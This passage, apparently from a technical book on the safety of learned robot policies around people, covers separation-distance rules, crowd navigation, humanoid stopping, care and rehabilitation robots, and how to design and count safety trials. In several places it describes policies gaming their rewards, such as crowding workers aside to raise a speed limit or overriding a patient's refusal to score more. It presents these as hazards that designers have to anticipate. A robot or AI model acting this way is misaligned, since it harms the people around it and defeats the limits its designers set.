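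More elaborate versions waste less time. The factory system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* surrounds each part of the arm with an imaginary sphere that grows with the robot's speed. Its monitoring made production take 11% longer than with no safety stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the rule into a control barrier condition. At each moment, the controller predicts how close the person could get while the robot reacts and brakes, and it limits the robot's speed to keep that distance above the minimum.

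All of these methods work beneath the policy, so a reward for fast delivery cannot outweigh them. But ISO developed them mainly for arms in work cells, and neither part of ISO 10218 covers mobile platforms, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

The rule also does not settle who has the right of way. A robot that parks at the entrance to an aisle and holds up a worker for ten minutes complies with it. A robot can also raise its own speed limit by driving people back. If it creeps towards a worker who is 1 metre away and the worker retreats to 2 metres, the limit more than doubles. A policy trained for throughput could learn to do this without breaking the rule, so designers still have to account for the time workers lose.

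### Robots that freeze and robots that push

A robot that always gives way may never get through a busy crossing. Suppose it needs 6 seconds without anyone in its path, and people walk past at random moments, *m* seconds apart on average. Its average wait is

*m*(e^(6/*m*) − 1) − 6 seconds.

The robot waits about 2 seconds if somebody passes every 10 seconds, 13 seconds if somebody passes every 3 seconds, and more than six and a half minutes if somebody passes every second. A modest increase in foot traffic can therefore make a robot that waits for people to pass an obstacle.

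Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They pointed out that better predictions of each person's path don't solve it, because in a dense enough crowd the predicted paths leave no gap. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's movements jointly with its own, including how people would adjust to it. In later trials in a university cafeteria, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it.

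However, the robot at the crossing also expects people to adjust, and it learned to drive at them. The danger arises when somebody doesn't adjust. A robot that edges into a gap at 0.15 metres per second can stop for a worker who keeps walking, but one that enters at 1.5 metres per second may not be able to. As in a match, designers can let the robot use its predictions to choose a route while a separate rule, here the separation distance, limits its speed.

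That arrangement still permits a slow robot to squeeze past people all day. A simple check is to compare how long workers wait for robots with how long robots wait for workers. If the policy has learned that people step aside, the workers' share of the waiting time will rise even though collisions stay at zero.

### Digit drops to its knees

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Earlier versions had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). On 15 September 2026 the company announced a version meant to work without barriers (Agility Robotics, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026).

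Agility says its robot, Digit, watches for people continuously and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", as quoted in Pearl (2026), *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the company's promotional video, in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Pearl and Tangermann both compared the movement to cowering.

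The movement probably has a mechanical purpose. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that industrial safety rules still rely on cutting the power, which does not make a walking humanoid safe. They built a small work cell for a Unitree G1, with a light curtain across the open side and a safety controller that sent the robot a halt signal. Established methods could assess everything up to that signal but could not certify the robot's response, because it depends on a balancing policy that runs on a computer with no safety rating.

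The robot's stopping time also determines how far away the light curtain has to be. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.6 metres for each second the robot needs to reach a balanced halt. A robot that took two seconds would need more than 3.2 metres, but the whole cell was only 3 metres long.

An earlier Digit already had a stop that kept the motors powered while the robot slowed down and then cut the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. If the robot kneels first, it has a much shorter distance to fall when the power goes off. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's representative describes a similar sequence for a humanoid that meets someone in an aisle. The robot has to recognise that it has met a person rather than a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself.

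Kneeling takes time, though, and a worker who comes round a corner may already be close. The press reports give no figures for how quickly Digit kneels, how far away it detects people or how often it fails to detect them. Digit also signals with lights and sounds before it moves, which should help workers keep clear. Claims Journal says legged humanoids remain less predictable around people than similar robots on wheels.

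A kneeling robot stops its task but still takes up space in the aisle, so workers have to walk round it, and someone with a trolley may have to turn back. Kneeling also loses working time, which gives the warehouse a reason to shorten the distance at which the robot reacts. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that a manager will be able to stop Agility's robot directly with a portable safety pendant. Digit 5 will ship in 2027, so there is no record yet of how it performs among workers.

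### When the robot sets the pace

Warehouse robots may hurt people more by speeding up their work than by colliding with them. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal analysed Amazon's internal injury records for 2016 to 2019 and found that the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. Most of these robots carried shelves inside areas closed to ordinary workers, so they had little chance to hit anyone. Reveal attributed the higher rate to the robots bringing goods to workers faster and the company raising its targets. Amazon disputed that account, and the two kinds of warehouse may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that robots caused the injuries.

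*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, by Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, tests how people respond to a robot's pace when they compete with it for money. Sixty participants each sat opposite a robot arm. Person and robot both had to count the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin with the right number. Each participant played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of up to $3.80. The researchers changed the arm's speed between rounds, so its score in a round ranged from about 5 to 45 points.

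If *h* is the person's score and *r* is the robot's, the person's chance of winning the prize was

(*h* − *r* + 50)/100.

An extra point always raised this chance by one percentage point, however fast the robot was, so a person who cared only about the money had no reason to slow down against a fast robot. Participants still slowed down slightly. Their scores fell by 1.7 points on average, or 8.4%, when the robot's score rose from 5 to 45. They also liked the faster robot less and rated their own ability lower, although their task had not changed. One participant found it "extremely nerve-racking" to see the robot's score climb.

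A follow-up by Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, changed the formula to (*h* + *r*)/100 for 60 new participants, so the robot's points helped the person. The discouragement disappeared, and there may even have been a slight improvement, though it was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants now liked the robot more when it was faster.

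The researchers attribute both results to how people avoid disappointment. A fast rival lowers a person's hopes, so losing hurts less and the person has less reason to work hard. When the robot's work raises those hopes, missing out hurts more and the person has more reason to work hard. The effects were small, and counting letters for two minutes is far easier than lifting boxes through a night shift. But the second experiment shows that an employer can turn the same robot from a rival into a help by changing how people earn their pay.

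In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019), people who shared a sequential task with robots did worse than people who shared it with other people. The money at stake was the same, so pay does not explain the difference. None of these experiments measured injuries or contact, but they suggest that a worker who already sees the robot as a rival may be less inclined to make room for it, which would raise *f* at the crossing.

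### Washing, dressing and feeding

Care robots can do useful work with very little force. In 2010, Chih-Hung King and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot with a springy arm wipe a small patch of debris off one person's upper arm, forearm, thigh and shin. It removed more than 96% of the debris while pressing with less than 3 newtons, which is less than one-fortieth of ISO's sustained limit for the chest. The robot achieved this with a programmed wiping motion, so a learned policy should not need much more force for the same task.

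Dressing is harder because the robot pulls on the person through cloth. If a sleeve catches on an elbow, the force can rise quickly even when the gripper is far from the arm. In 2018, Zackory Erickson and colleagues at the same institute trained a neural network in simulation to predict how hard the garment would press on the arm, given the forces and movements at the gripper and a possible next movement. The controller compared several such movements and chose one mainly to avoid high predicted forces.

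A real robot used this method to pull the sleeve of a hospital gown onto the arms of ten people. It usually guided the sleeve round the fist and elbow when it predicted 0.2 seconds ahead, but the sleeve caught on them when it predicted less far ahead. Nobody had programmed the robot to go round an elbow, so a penalty on predicted force was enough to produce that skill. But the volunteers had agreed to be dressed, just as the people in ContactRL's handovers were willing to give up the object.

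When a robot is dressing a patient, the patient pulling away can produce the same rise in force as a caught sleeve. If the robot works around that resistance when the patient is pulling away, it is dressing someone who has refused. One way to tell the two apart is for the robot to stop moving. The pull from a caught sleeve should settle once the gripper is still, so if the force keeps changing, the patient is probably moving.

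Force limits give a weak patient little protection in this situation. A patient who can pull with 15 newtons could escape from GentleHumanoid's simulated hug but not from the ordinary policy's, although both held on with far less force than ISO allows. For a robot that holds someone, the useful limit is the force that person can overcome.

Feeding depends even less on force. A patient can refuse a spoon by closing their lips or turning their head, and the robot should withdraw before it measures any contact. A policy rewarded for each mouthful may instead learn to move the spoon in whenever the mouth opens, even when the patient is starting to say "stop". A camera that tracks the mouth would not prevent this unless the system also responds to speech.

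### Robots that resist on purpose

Some rehabilitation robots resist the patient's movements because the effort is part of the treatment. In the simplest method, the robot applies a force *F* = −*Bv*, where *v* is the velocity of the patient's hand and *B* sets the difficulty, so the patient feels as if they are moving through thick liquid. With *B* at 30 newton seconds per metre, a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second meets 6 newtons of resistance.

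A patient can easily refuse such a robot by stopping, because the force disappears when *v* is zero. The robot can slow the hand but cannot drag it. A robot that helps a weak arm along a path is riskier in this respect because it can keep moving the arm after the patient has stopped trying. It should therefore add force only while the patient is moving towards the target, unless the therapist has chosen passive exercise.

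Other robots push the hand further off course when it strays. James Patton and colleagues reported in 2006 that the reaching movements of stroke survivors improved after training with forces that magnified their errors, but not after training with forces that reduced them. Opposing a patient can therefore be good treatment. But because the force grows with the error, the robot pushes hardest during the worst movements, so its force needs a low cap.

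A patient who pushes against a rehabilitation robot has agreed to do so as exercise, but the same push against a robot that is washing them may mean they want it to stop. Even during an exercise, the robot should treat a sudden reversal, a grip on the frame or a spoken "stop" as a sign that the patient no longer agrees.

### What resistance reveals about a patient's wishes

Engineers usually call an unexpected force a disturbance and design the controller to cancel it. With a patient, cancelling the force also discards information. Suppose there is a 10% chance, at some point in a wash, that the patient wants the robot to stop. Patients who want that pull away 60% of the time, and those who don't pull away 5% of the time, perhaps because of an itch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient who pulls away wants to stop is

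(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%.

One pull has raised the estimate from 10% to 57%. The robot gets this information without any extra work, and for a patient who cannot speak, it may be the only information available.

If the patient has frequent spasms and pulls away 30% of the time without wanting to stop, the same pull raises the estimated chance that they want to stop to only 18%. Pausing is still better if continuing against the patient's wishes is more than 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. This should be true for most patients, because a pause takes only a few seconds, while unwanted washing can hurt or frighten someone.

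Stillness is weaker evidence than pulling away. If a patient is so weak that they almost never pull away, whatever they want, their stillness leaves the estimate at 10%. A robot that treats lack of resistance as consent will rate consent as most likely in the patients least able to refuse. These patients need another way to stop it, such as a switch they can operate with a finger, a glance or a breath.

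Designers should be careful about penalizing resistance in the reward. If they subtract points whenever the patient's arm moves against the robot, the policy can score higher by gripping the arm too firmly for it to move. If they subtract points only when the patient succeeds in stopping the task, the policy gains by making the task hard to stop. The remedy for baiting in matches works better. If a refusal ends the training round at the score the policy expected just before it, the policy gains nothing by overriding the refusal. A separate limit on grip force would still be necessary, since a real patient may not manage to refuse in a way the sensors detect.

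### When the patient doesn't mean to move

One objection is that many patients move involuntarily. A person with Parkinson's disease may want lunch while their hand or jaw shakes about five times a second. A robot that withdrew the spoon at every shake would leave them hungry, which also goes against their wishes.

Tremor is fairly easy to separate from a deliberate pull because it goes back and forth. If the robot averages the force over one second, five complete shakes cancel out, while a steady pull of 8 newtons remains 8 newtons. This averaging can delay the robot's detection of a refusal by up to a second. The robot's force therefore has to be low enough to be harmless during that second, as with the methods that classify a touch as deliberate or accidental.

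Spasticity, which is common after a stroke, is more difficult. The muscles tighten by reflex when stretched, and they tighten more when stretched faster. Clinicians test for it by moving the limb slowly and then quickly. A dressing robot could slow down and check whether the resistance falls. If it does, a reflex is more likely, though a frightened patient might also relax when the robot slows. Some people with dementia stiffen involuntarily when anyone moves their limbs, and more force can make the stiffness worse. In both conditions, pushing harder is a poor response even when the resistance is involuntary.

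An involuntary movement can also be a good reason to stop. A patient who jerks an arm away from scalding water hasn't decided to refuse the wash, but the reflex is the best available sign that something is wrong. The robot therefore shouldn't ignore a movement just because it was involuntary. As with any unexpected contact, it should first stop adding force, and in nearly all of these cases it should also pause the task. It can then resume slowly after a spasm, change the temperature or the grip if something hurts, or end the task if the patient has refused.

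A robot may need to keep holding a patient after it stops its task. If it is supporting a patient who has started to slip, letting go could cause a fall, so it should hold their weight with as little force as possible and call a carer. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may say "no" when they mean "yes". The robot should still pause when it hears "no", because a mistaken pause does little harm, and then check using a second signal that the patient can give reliably.

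Sometimes a patient resists care they need, such as having an infected wound cleaned, and cannot understand why they need it. Nurses respond by waiting, explaining or having someone else try, and in rare cases by acting against the patient's wishes under legal safeguards. A robot that pulled harder would be overriding the patient's wishes on the basis of a force reading. It should back off and leave that decision to a person who can be held accountable for it.

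## Training against simulated opponents and testing with people

A robot is unlikely to learn to back off from a patient or player who resists unless someone resisted it during training, and in most training that person is simulated. Before the robot meets people, its designers need evidence that what it learned will work outside the simulation. The Fencing Game project trained a robot in a simulator and then had 16 people play against it.

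### From a simulated fencer to a real one

*Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* describes the game in full. A person and a robot each hold a polystyrene bat, with an invisible spherical target between them. The person attacks the target and the robot defends it. The person earns 1 point for every hundredth of a second that their bat is inside the target without touching the robot's bat, and loses 10 points if the bats touch inside the target. A game lasts 20 seconds, so a perfect score is 2,000. The game is zero-sum, and the robot tries to keep the person's score as low as possible.

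The robot therefore gains only from contact between the bats, and it gains no more from a hard knock than from a light one. The robot was a PR2, an adult-sized research robot with two seven-jointed arms and a base that stayed still during play. Its policy received the time and the positions and velocities of the two bats, but nothing about the person's hands, arms or head, so it could not have learned to keep away from the person's face.

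The researchers trained two simulated PR2s, an attacker and a defender, in two phases. In the first phase, they trained the attacker against the newest defender, then the defender against the newest attacker, and did this twice. An extra reward encouraged the robots to explore while they learned to control their arms. In the second phase, the score was the only reward, and each robot practised against a randomly chosen earlier version of its opponent. This helps prevent each robot from learning to beat its opponent's latest strategy while forgetting how to beat the previous one.

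The researchers ran the second phase six times from the same starting pair, producing six defenders. They compared the defenders' speed, smoothness, kinetic energy and other movement features over 600 games each, and kept the three that differed most.

To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers sent the same commands to both and recorded the position and angle of the hand at each step, *s*. A search algorithm then adjusted the damping, friction and inertia of the simulated joints, along with the settings of the arm's controller, to minimise

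Σ (*s*_real − *s*_simulated)²

over the whole movement. This sum contains no forces. A good match shows that the simulated arm moves like the real one, but not that it hits like the real one.

The policy chose a small shift in the hand's position and angle, and a simpler controller turned this into motor commands. The researchers capped that controller's output "conservatively to prevent possible human injury", but they give no figure for the resulting force or speed. They also drew a safety line on the floor, and players stood behind it with their feet planted.

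### What the two fencing studies measured

In the first study, 16 adults (average age 29) played five games against each of four policies: the three selected defenders and the one from the end of the first phase. Players could not move their feet, but their heart rate still peaked above its level during a short walk in 92.6% of the games, and 20% to 58% above that level in 29% of them. Fourteen of the 16 found such games entertaining, and 13 said they would like to exercise with a competitive robot in future.

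Exercise accounted for only part of the rise in players' heart rates. When heart rates were higher, players more often described the games as mentally demanding, motivating, frustrating or intimidating. Players ranked the first-phase policy as easier and less enjoyable than the others, but everyone had played it first, so getting used to the game may explain some of the difference.

In the second study, ten of the same people played ten games against one of the trained policies and ten against a hand-written strategy. The strategy kept the robot's bat between the target and the nearest part of the person's bat, with some random variation. Players averaged 349 points against the trained policy and 384 against the hand-written one. They improved by about 16 points per game against the trained policy and 30 against the other. Seven of the ten thought the trained policy was more intelligent,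 but they enjoyed the two about equally.

The trained policy was thus slightly better at defending and harder for opponents to work out. This is a small gain over a hand-written rule of three equations, which an engineer can inspect line by line. The rule might well be the better choice for a robot that plays close to people.

The researchers in both studies wanted to know whether people would accept a robot opponent and find it challenging, so they recorded scores, heart rates, arm movements and opinions. The results are good evidence that people do. The researchers did not set out to measure injury, and the results provide little evidence about how a learned policy behaves around a human body, because the soft bats, the fixed base and the safety line made a harmful blow unlikely whatever the policy did.

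*Physical Gameplay in Robotics* (Yang, 2023), a thesis by the first author of the fencing paper, describes later fencing policies trained with a method that gives one player an advantage by letting it account for how the other will respond. Two of the best attackers learned to draw the defending robot's arm into awkward postures that it was slow to move out of. A similar tactic used against a person could leave their arm overstretched when the next blow arrives.

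### What self-play leaves out

The fencing robot trained against another PR2, which moves slightly more slowly than a person. The partner also could not feel pain, tire or panic, and each of these affects what happens when a robot touches someone.

In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), two simulated humanoids fight each other. The reward for hitting the opponent's head or torso is proportional to the force of the blow, and knocking the opponent down adds 50 points. A blow may unbalance the simulated opponent, but once it regains its balance it fights as well as before. A person in pain from a hard punch may double over, turn away or drop their guard. The policy never trained against an opponent in that state, and its reward still favours hitting again.

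Like the robot in the warehouse aisle, a robot trained against simulated opponents that never tire can learn to rely on others to get out of its way. Suppose it runs at an opponent at 1.5 metres per second, and the opponent always steps aside within 0.3 seconds. The robot can learn to keep going until it is 45 centimetres away. A tired person who needs 0.5 seconds to step aside would have to start moving when the robot was still 75 centimetres away.

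A person who panics may freeze, run into a wall or grab the robot's arm. Self-play tends to eliminate such behaviour early in training because it loses points, so the finished policy has little or no experience of it.

Simulated impacts are also approximate. In the two-body collision model, peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, so a simulated chest four times too stiff doubles the force. If a policy is trained with a penalty on force, that penalty would then be based on the wrong values. Engineers can calibrate contact models against real collisions. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) describes a test rig for this that records force, speed and displacement as a robot arm strikes stand-ins for the human body. But a calibrated model may not carry over to another robot. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*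 reported 2,250 collision measurements on three robots and concluded that engineers still have to measure the forces on site.

Some simulators miss certain collisions. *EvoPlan* (2026), a study of robot navigation, used a simulator that records a collision only when something blocks the robot as it tries to move. The simulator records nothing when a person walks into a stationary robot, so a robot that stopped in front of people would appear perfectly safe.

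Small errors in movement matter too. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a robot for a tabletop game in which each player moves a striker to hit a ball. The robot's policy often chose the right velocity, but the real striker missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. In fencing, an error of that size could make the bat hit a player's knuckles.

### More realistic training opponents

Training against a pool of past opponents, as in the Fencing Game's second phase, makes a policy more robust to different tactics. Yin and colleagues used a related method, fictitious self-play, to train their boxing robots. Each policy learns to do well against a mixture of its opponent's past strategies, so if the opponent used to feint left and now feints right, the policy has to keep guarding against both. However, every opponent in the pool is still a robot trained for the same score, so the policy encounters more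 tactics but not pain, fatigue or a human body.

Designers can also train an opponent to cause accidents. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a virtual worker into simulations of six industrial robot cells, each with a deliberate safety flaw. Every 0.2 seconds the worker chose one of 36 combinations of walking and bending, and a separate check tested whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a barrier. Eight moves can be combined in 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, ways, which is too many to try one by one.

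The search algorithm therefore earned a reward when the worker touched the robot while it was moving fast enough to exceed ISO's force limit for the body part touched. It lost points if a sequence ended without such a contact, and lost more the safer the final situation was. This steered the search towards near misses and then towards accidents. In 60 test runs, it missed the flaw once, while a random search missed it seven times. This suggests that the algorithm is more reliable than random search, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

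Some of the accidents the method finds may be unrealistic. For example, the software counts a touch as dangerous even if that part of the robot is moving away from the person, so an engineer has to replay and judge each case. The method also assumes the robot always responds to the same human action in the same way. A policy that picks its moves partly at random does not, so testers would have to replay each dangerous sequence many times.

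Varying the simulated physics prepares a policy for a slippery floor or a worn joint, but not for a person's behavior. In the touchdown game, Wu and colleagues used the same random variation in physics to train policies with all five methods, and the policies still differed widely in how often they stayed safe against a human opponent.

Data on human movement can fill part of this gap. *MobileH2R* (2025) describes a mobile robot that learned to take objects from people using only computer-generated examples. Even the best version of the robot touched the person in 10.9% of tests. The rate was higher with poorer examples, rising to 16.1% when the researchers removed the part that showed how to avoid obstacles ahead of time, and to 19.8% when they instead removed the limits on the robot's final position.

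Another weakness of replayed human movement is that the simulated person does not react to the robot. A robot can learn from these replays where people tend to go, but not how they respond when something blocks or hits them.

Designers should also score safety separately from task completion. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tested four learned policies for robot arms around simulated people who moved about and interrupted the task. The policy that completed the most tasks (19%) was not the safest, and the safest still collided with the person in about 10% of trials.

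### A ladder of tests

No simulated opponent is enough like a person for designers to take a robot straight from simulation to the public. A safer approach is a series of tests, each exposing people to slightly more risk than the last, with the robot having to pass each test before the next.

| Test | What it can reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with hostile opponents | Situations in which the robot causes an accident | Opponents trained against the finished policy no longer find a dangerous contact |
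| Force and pressure measurement | How hard the robot can strike or press | Every relevant contact stays within the limit for that part of the body |
| Dummies and tissue samples | Falls, broken bones, cuts | The risk of injury per collision is acceptable, given how often the robot collides |
| Trained volunteers | How people react, and how the robot responds | The robot completes a number of games fixed in advance, with no injury and no force above the limit |
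| Ordinary users under supervision | Behaviour that trained volunteers don't show | The number of injury-free games supports the claimed injury rate for the people who will use the robot |

The simulated opponents have to train against the finished policy, because opponents that trained alongside it may never have tested for the weaknesses that remain.

### Measuring force and pressure

ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) gives the methods for the second test, to help engineers apply ISO's contact limits. A tester places a measuring instrument where part of a person's body could be, lets the robot hit it, and compares the readings with the limit for that body part. If the robot fails, the engineers can modify it but must then repeat the whole test.

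The instrument has a pad and a spring that compress roughly as much as human tissue, with a force sensor behind them and a pressure-sensitive foil in front. The data for the spring come from experiments on people. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, for example, reports pain tests on 112 volunteers at 29 places on the body.

ISO's specification distinguishes four types of contact by whether the force builds up slowly or quickly and whether the body part can move away. Slow contact is a push if the body part is free and a pinch if it is trapped. Fast contact is an impact if the body part is free and a crush if it is trapped. Testers don't normally have to measure pushes, because a person can easily get away from one. This exemption is risky in a contest, because a push can cause a fall. The specification does not cover falls, and it excludes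 consumer and medical robots, although testers may use its methods for them.

During an impact test, the instrument is bolted to a rigid frame, while a real arm or chest would recoil. Testers therefore have to convert the reading. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a test protocol from an EU-funded project, shows how. If the force rises to its peak *F* over a time *T* like the first quarter of a sine wave, and has stopped the robot by then, the robot's effective mass is

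*m*ᴿ = (2/π)*FT*/*v*,

where *v* is its speed at contact. The force on a body part of mass *m*ᴴ that is free to move is then

*F* × √(*m*ᴴ/(*m*ᴴ + *m*ᴿ)),

which follows from the same two-body model that ISO uses for its speed limits.

In the protocol's worked example, the robot hits the instrument three times at 0.5 metres per second, and the highest reading is 330 newtons after 0.24 seconds. This gives the robot an effective mass of 101 kilograms. With an assumed mass of 50 kilograms for the person, the converted force is 191 newtons. The forearm's limit is 320 newtons, so the robot passes only after the conversion. The result depends heavily on the mass assumed for the person. COVR uses 5 kilograms for a hand, compared with 0.6 in ISO's speed formula, and the higher figure is more cautious here because it reduces the reading less.

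Learned policies are harder to test this way because a robot that responds to an opponent has no fixed path. An industrial arm usually repeats one, so the tester can put the instrument at the points where a collision is most likely. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports that collision force varies with the arm's speed and with where in its workspace it hits, including the height. A few test points therefore cannot represent a whole match.

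One solution is to test the caps beneath the policy instead. COVR requires testers to switch off every protective measure that is not safety-rated (certified to work reliably). If the robot has no safety-rated way to limit collision energy, they have to test it at its maximum speed. A policy's learned gentleness doesn't count by that standard, so a tester would judge ContactRL's arm by the roughly 130 newtons that its energy limit allows.

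Repeated measurements can also vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, for a contact with a limit of 140. If the readings follow a normal distribution and 44 is their standard deviation, about one in six would exceed the limit. COVR calls for three repeats, and a robot like this would pass all three 57% of the time, so three are too few for a robot that will touch people often. Some of the variation came from how squarely the robot hit the instrument, but that will also vary when it hits people.

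### From dummies to ordinary users

Dummies can show what happens after the first contact, such as a fall. The crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard used a criterion from the car industry, which accepts a 5% probability of serious injury. That risk might be tolerable for a rare crash, but not for a game with frequent collisions. If each collision carried that risk, a robot that collided with a player once in 100 games would seriously injure someone about once in 2,000 games.

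Dummies are poor at showing cuts and bruises, so researchers also use animal tissue. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports 720 tests in which a pendulum with an edged or pointed tip struck pig feet, used as stand-ins for human hands. The feet were free to swing back, and their injuries differed significantly from those in earlier tests with clamped samples. Testers therefore shouldn't use results for a clamped hand to predict injuries to a free one, or the reverse.

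Paez-Granados and Billard point out that whether a person falls also depends on whether they saw the robot coming. Dummies and tissue cannot react, so only tests with people can show this effect.

The first volunteers should be healthy adults who know how the robot moves, wear protection and can stop it at any moment. The Fencing Game sensibly slowed the robot down for two warm-up games. Once the robot is at full speed, the organisers should tell the volunteers to win, because careful people make any robot look safer. They can also ask volunteers to do things that self-play leaves out, such as freezing, turning their back or holding on to the robot's arm. Nobody can ethically test how the robot responds to someone in serious pain, so the designers have to decide that response in advance, for example by having the robot stop and back away after any hard contact.

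Ordinary users join the tests last because they are the least predictable. Results from young adults don't apply to children, older people or patients, so these groups need separate tests.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot has a probability *p* of injuring someone in each game. The chance that it gets through *n* games without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest injury rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

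*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

*Physical AI* gives this formula for robot trials in general. With no failures in 10 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. With none in 50, it could be as high as 5.8%, and with none in 360, which is the number of handovers in the ContactRL study, about 0.8%. The Fencing Game's two studies total 520 games. Even if nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could be nearly 0.6%, or about one game in 170.

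The formula assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. In a simulator, testers can ensure this by starting each trial from a fresh random state, as *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends. Trials with people break this assumption because people learn and tire. Players in the second fencing study, for example, scored more as they gained experience.

Repeated trials with the same few people also provide less evidence than the same number of trials with different people. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the evidence for how a robot handles new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to people. ContactRL's 360 handovers involved 12 volunteers. If the risk depends mainly on who the person is, the effective sample size is closer to 12, and a record with no failures would be consistent with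 a failure rate of up to 22%.

When a test includes some failures, testers can calculate a range for the true safe rate. Suppose a robot is safe in nine trials out of ten, as S2C's defender was against a person. The exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, finds the lowest true rate that would produce nine or more safe trials at least 2.5% of the time, and the highest that would produce nine or fewer at least 2.5% of the time. This gives a range of about 55% to 99.7%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses an approximate method, the Wilson interval, which gives 60% to 98%. By either method, the robot could be nearly perfect or could fail in four trials out of ten.

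The robot in *KlaskTron* won one game in ten against a recreational player, but by the exact method its true chance of winning could be as high as 44%. Comparisons between robots are just as uncertain when samples are small. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and 11 of 17. The plausible ranges for the two policies overlap because there were so few trials, but the percentages alone, 83% and 65%, would make the first look clearly better. Researchers should therefore always give the number of trials along with the percentage.

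### One injury in 10,000 games

Testers need about 30,000 games without an injury to claim with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in at most one game in 10,000. If one injury occurs, they need about 47,000 games in total. Playing 30,000 games would take about 420 hours at the Fencing Game's pace of one 20-second game every 50 seconds, or 5,000 hours of play if each game lasted ten minutes.

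A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 games without an injury. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true injury rate of about one injury per 280,000 games.

Better statistical methods reduce the amount of testing only a little. *Physical AI* describes a way of comparing policies that lets testers stop early and cuts the number of trials by up to 32%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes another that combines real and simulated trials. If the simulation predicts reality well, this method cuts the number of real trials by up to a quarter, which would still leave at least 22,500 of 30,000 games.

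Testers can reduce the number of trials much further by splitting the claim in two. Suppose they want to show that hard contact happens in at most one game in 100, and that at most one hard contact in 100 causes an injury. Each claim needs about 300 trials without a failure, the first in games with people and the second in collisions with dummies. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one injury in 10,000 games, from 600 trials instead of 30,000. Confidence in the combined result is lower, but still at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that dummies represent the players well and that every injury comes from hard contact, so it leaves out injuries such as a knee twisted while following a feint.

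### Testing a retrained policy

These results apply only to the policy that was tested, since retraining can change how a robot moves even when its designers change nothing else. In the Fencing Game's second phase, the six defenders began as the same policy and trained for the same score, but chance differences in training gave them measurably different speeds and styles. Finding one of them safe would not have shown that the other five were.

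COVR's protocol requires a new validation after any change to the robot's program. Playing 30,000 new games for each update would be impractical for a policy updated monthly, so designers have a strong reason to make updates rare. A robot that keeps learning while it plays is even harder to test, because its policy has changed by the time the results are available.

Testing many versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. A robot that injures someone an average of once every 10,000 games has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-game test. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first that passes, it has a 64% chance of releasing one. The team should therefore report every version it tested, including the ones that failed.

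If designers keep the caps on force and speed in a separate controller that retraining doesn't alter, force measurements made at those caps should still apply to the new policy. The tests against hostile simulated opponents and with people need to be repeated, because their results depend on what the policy does within the caps.
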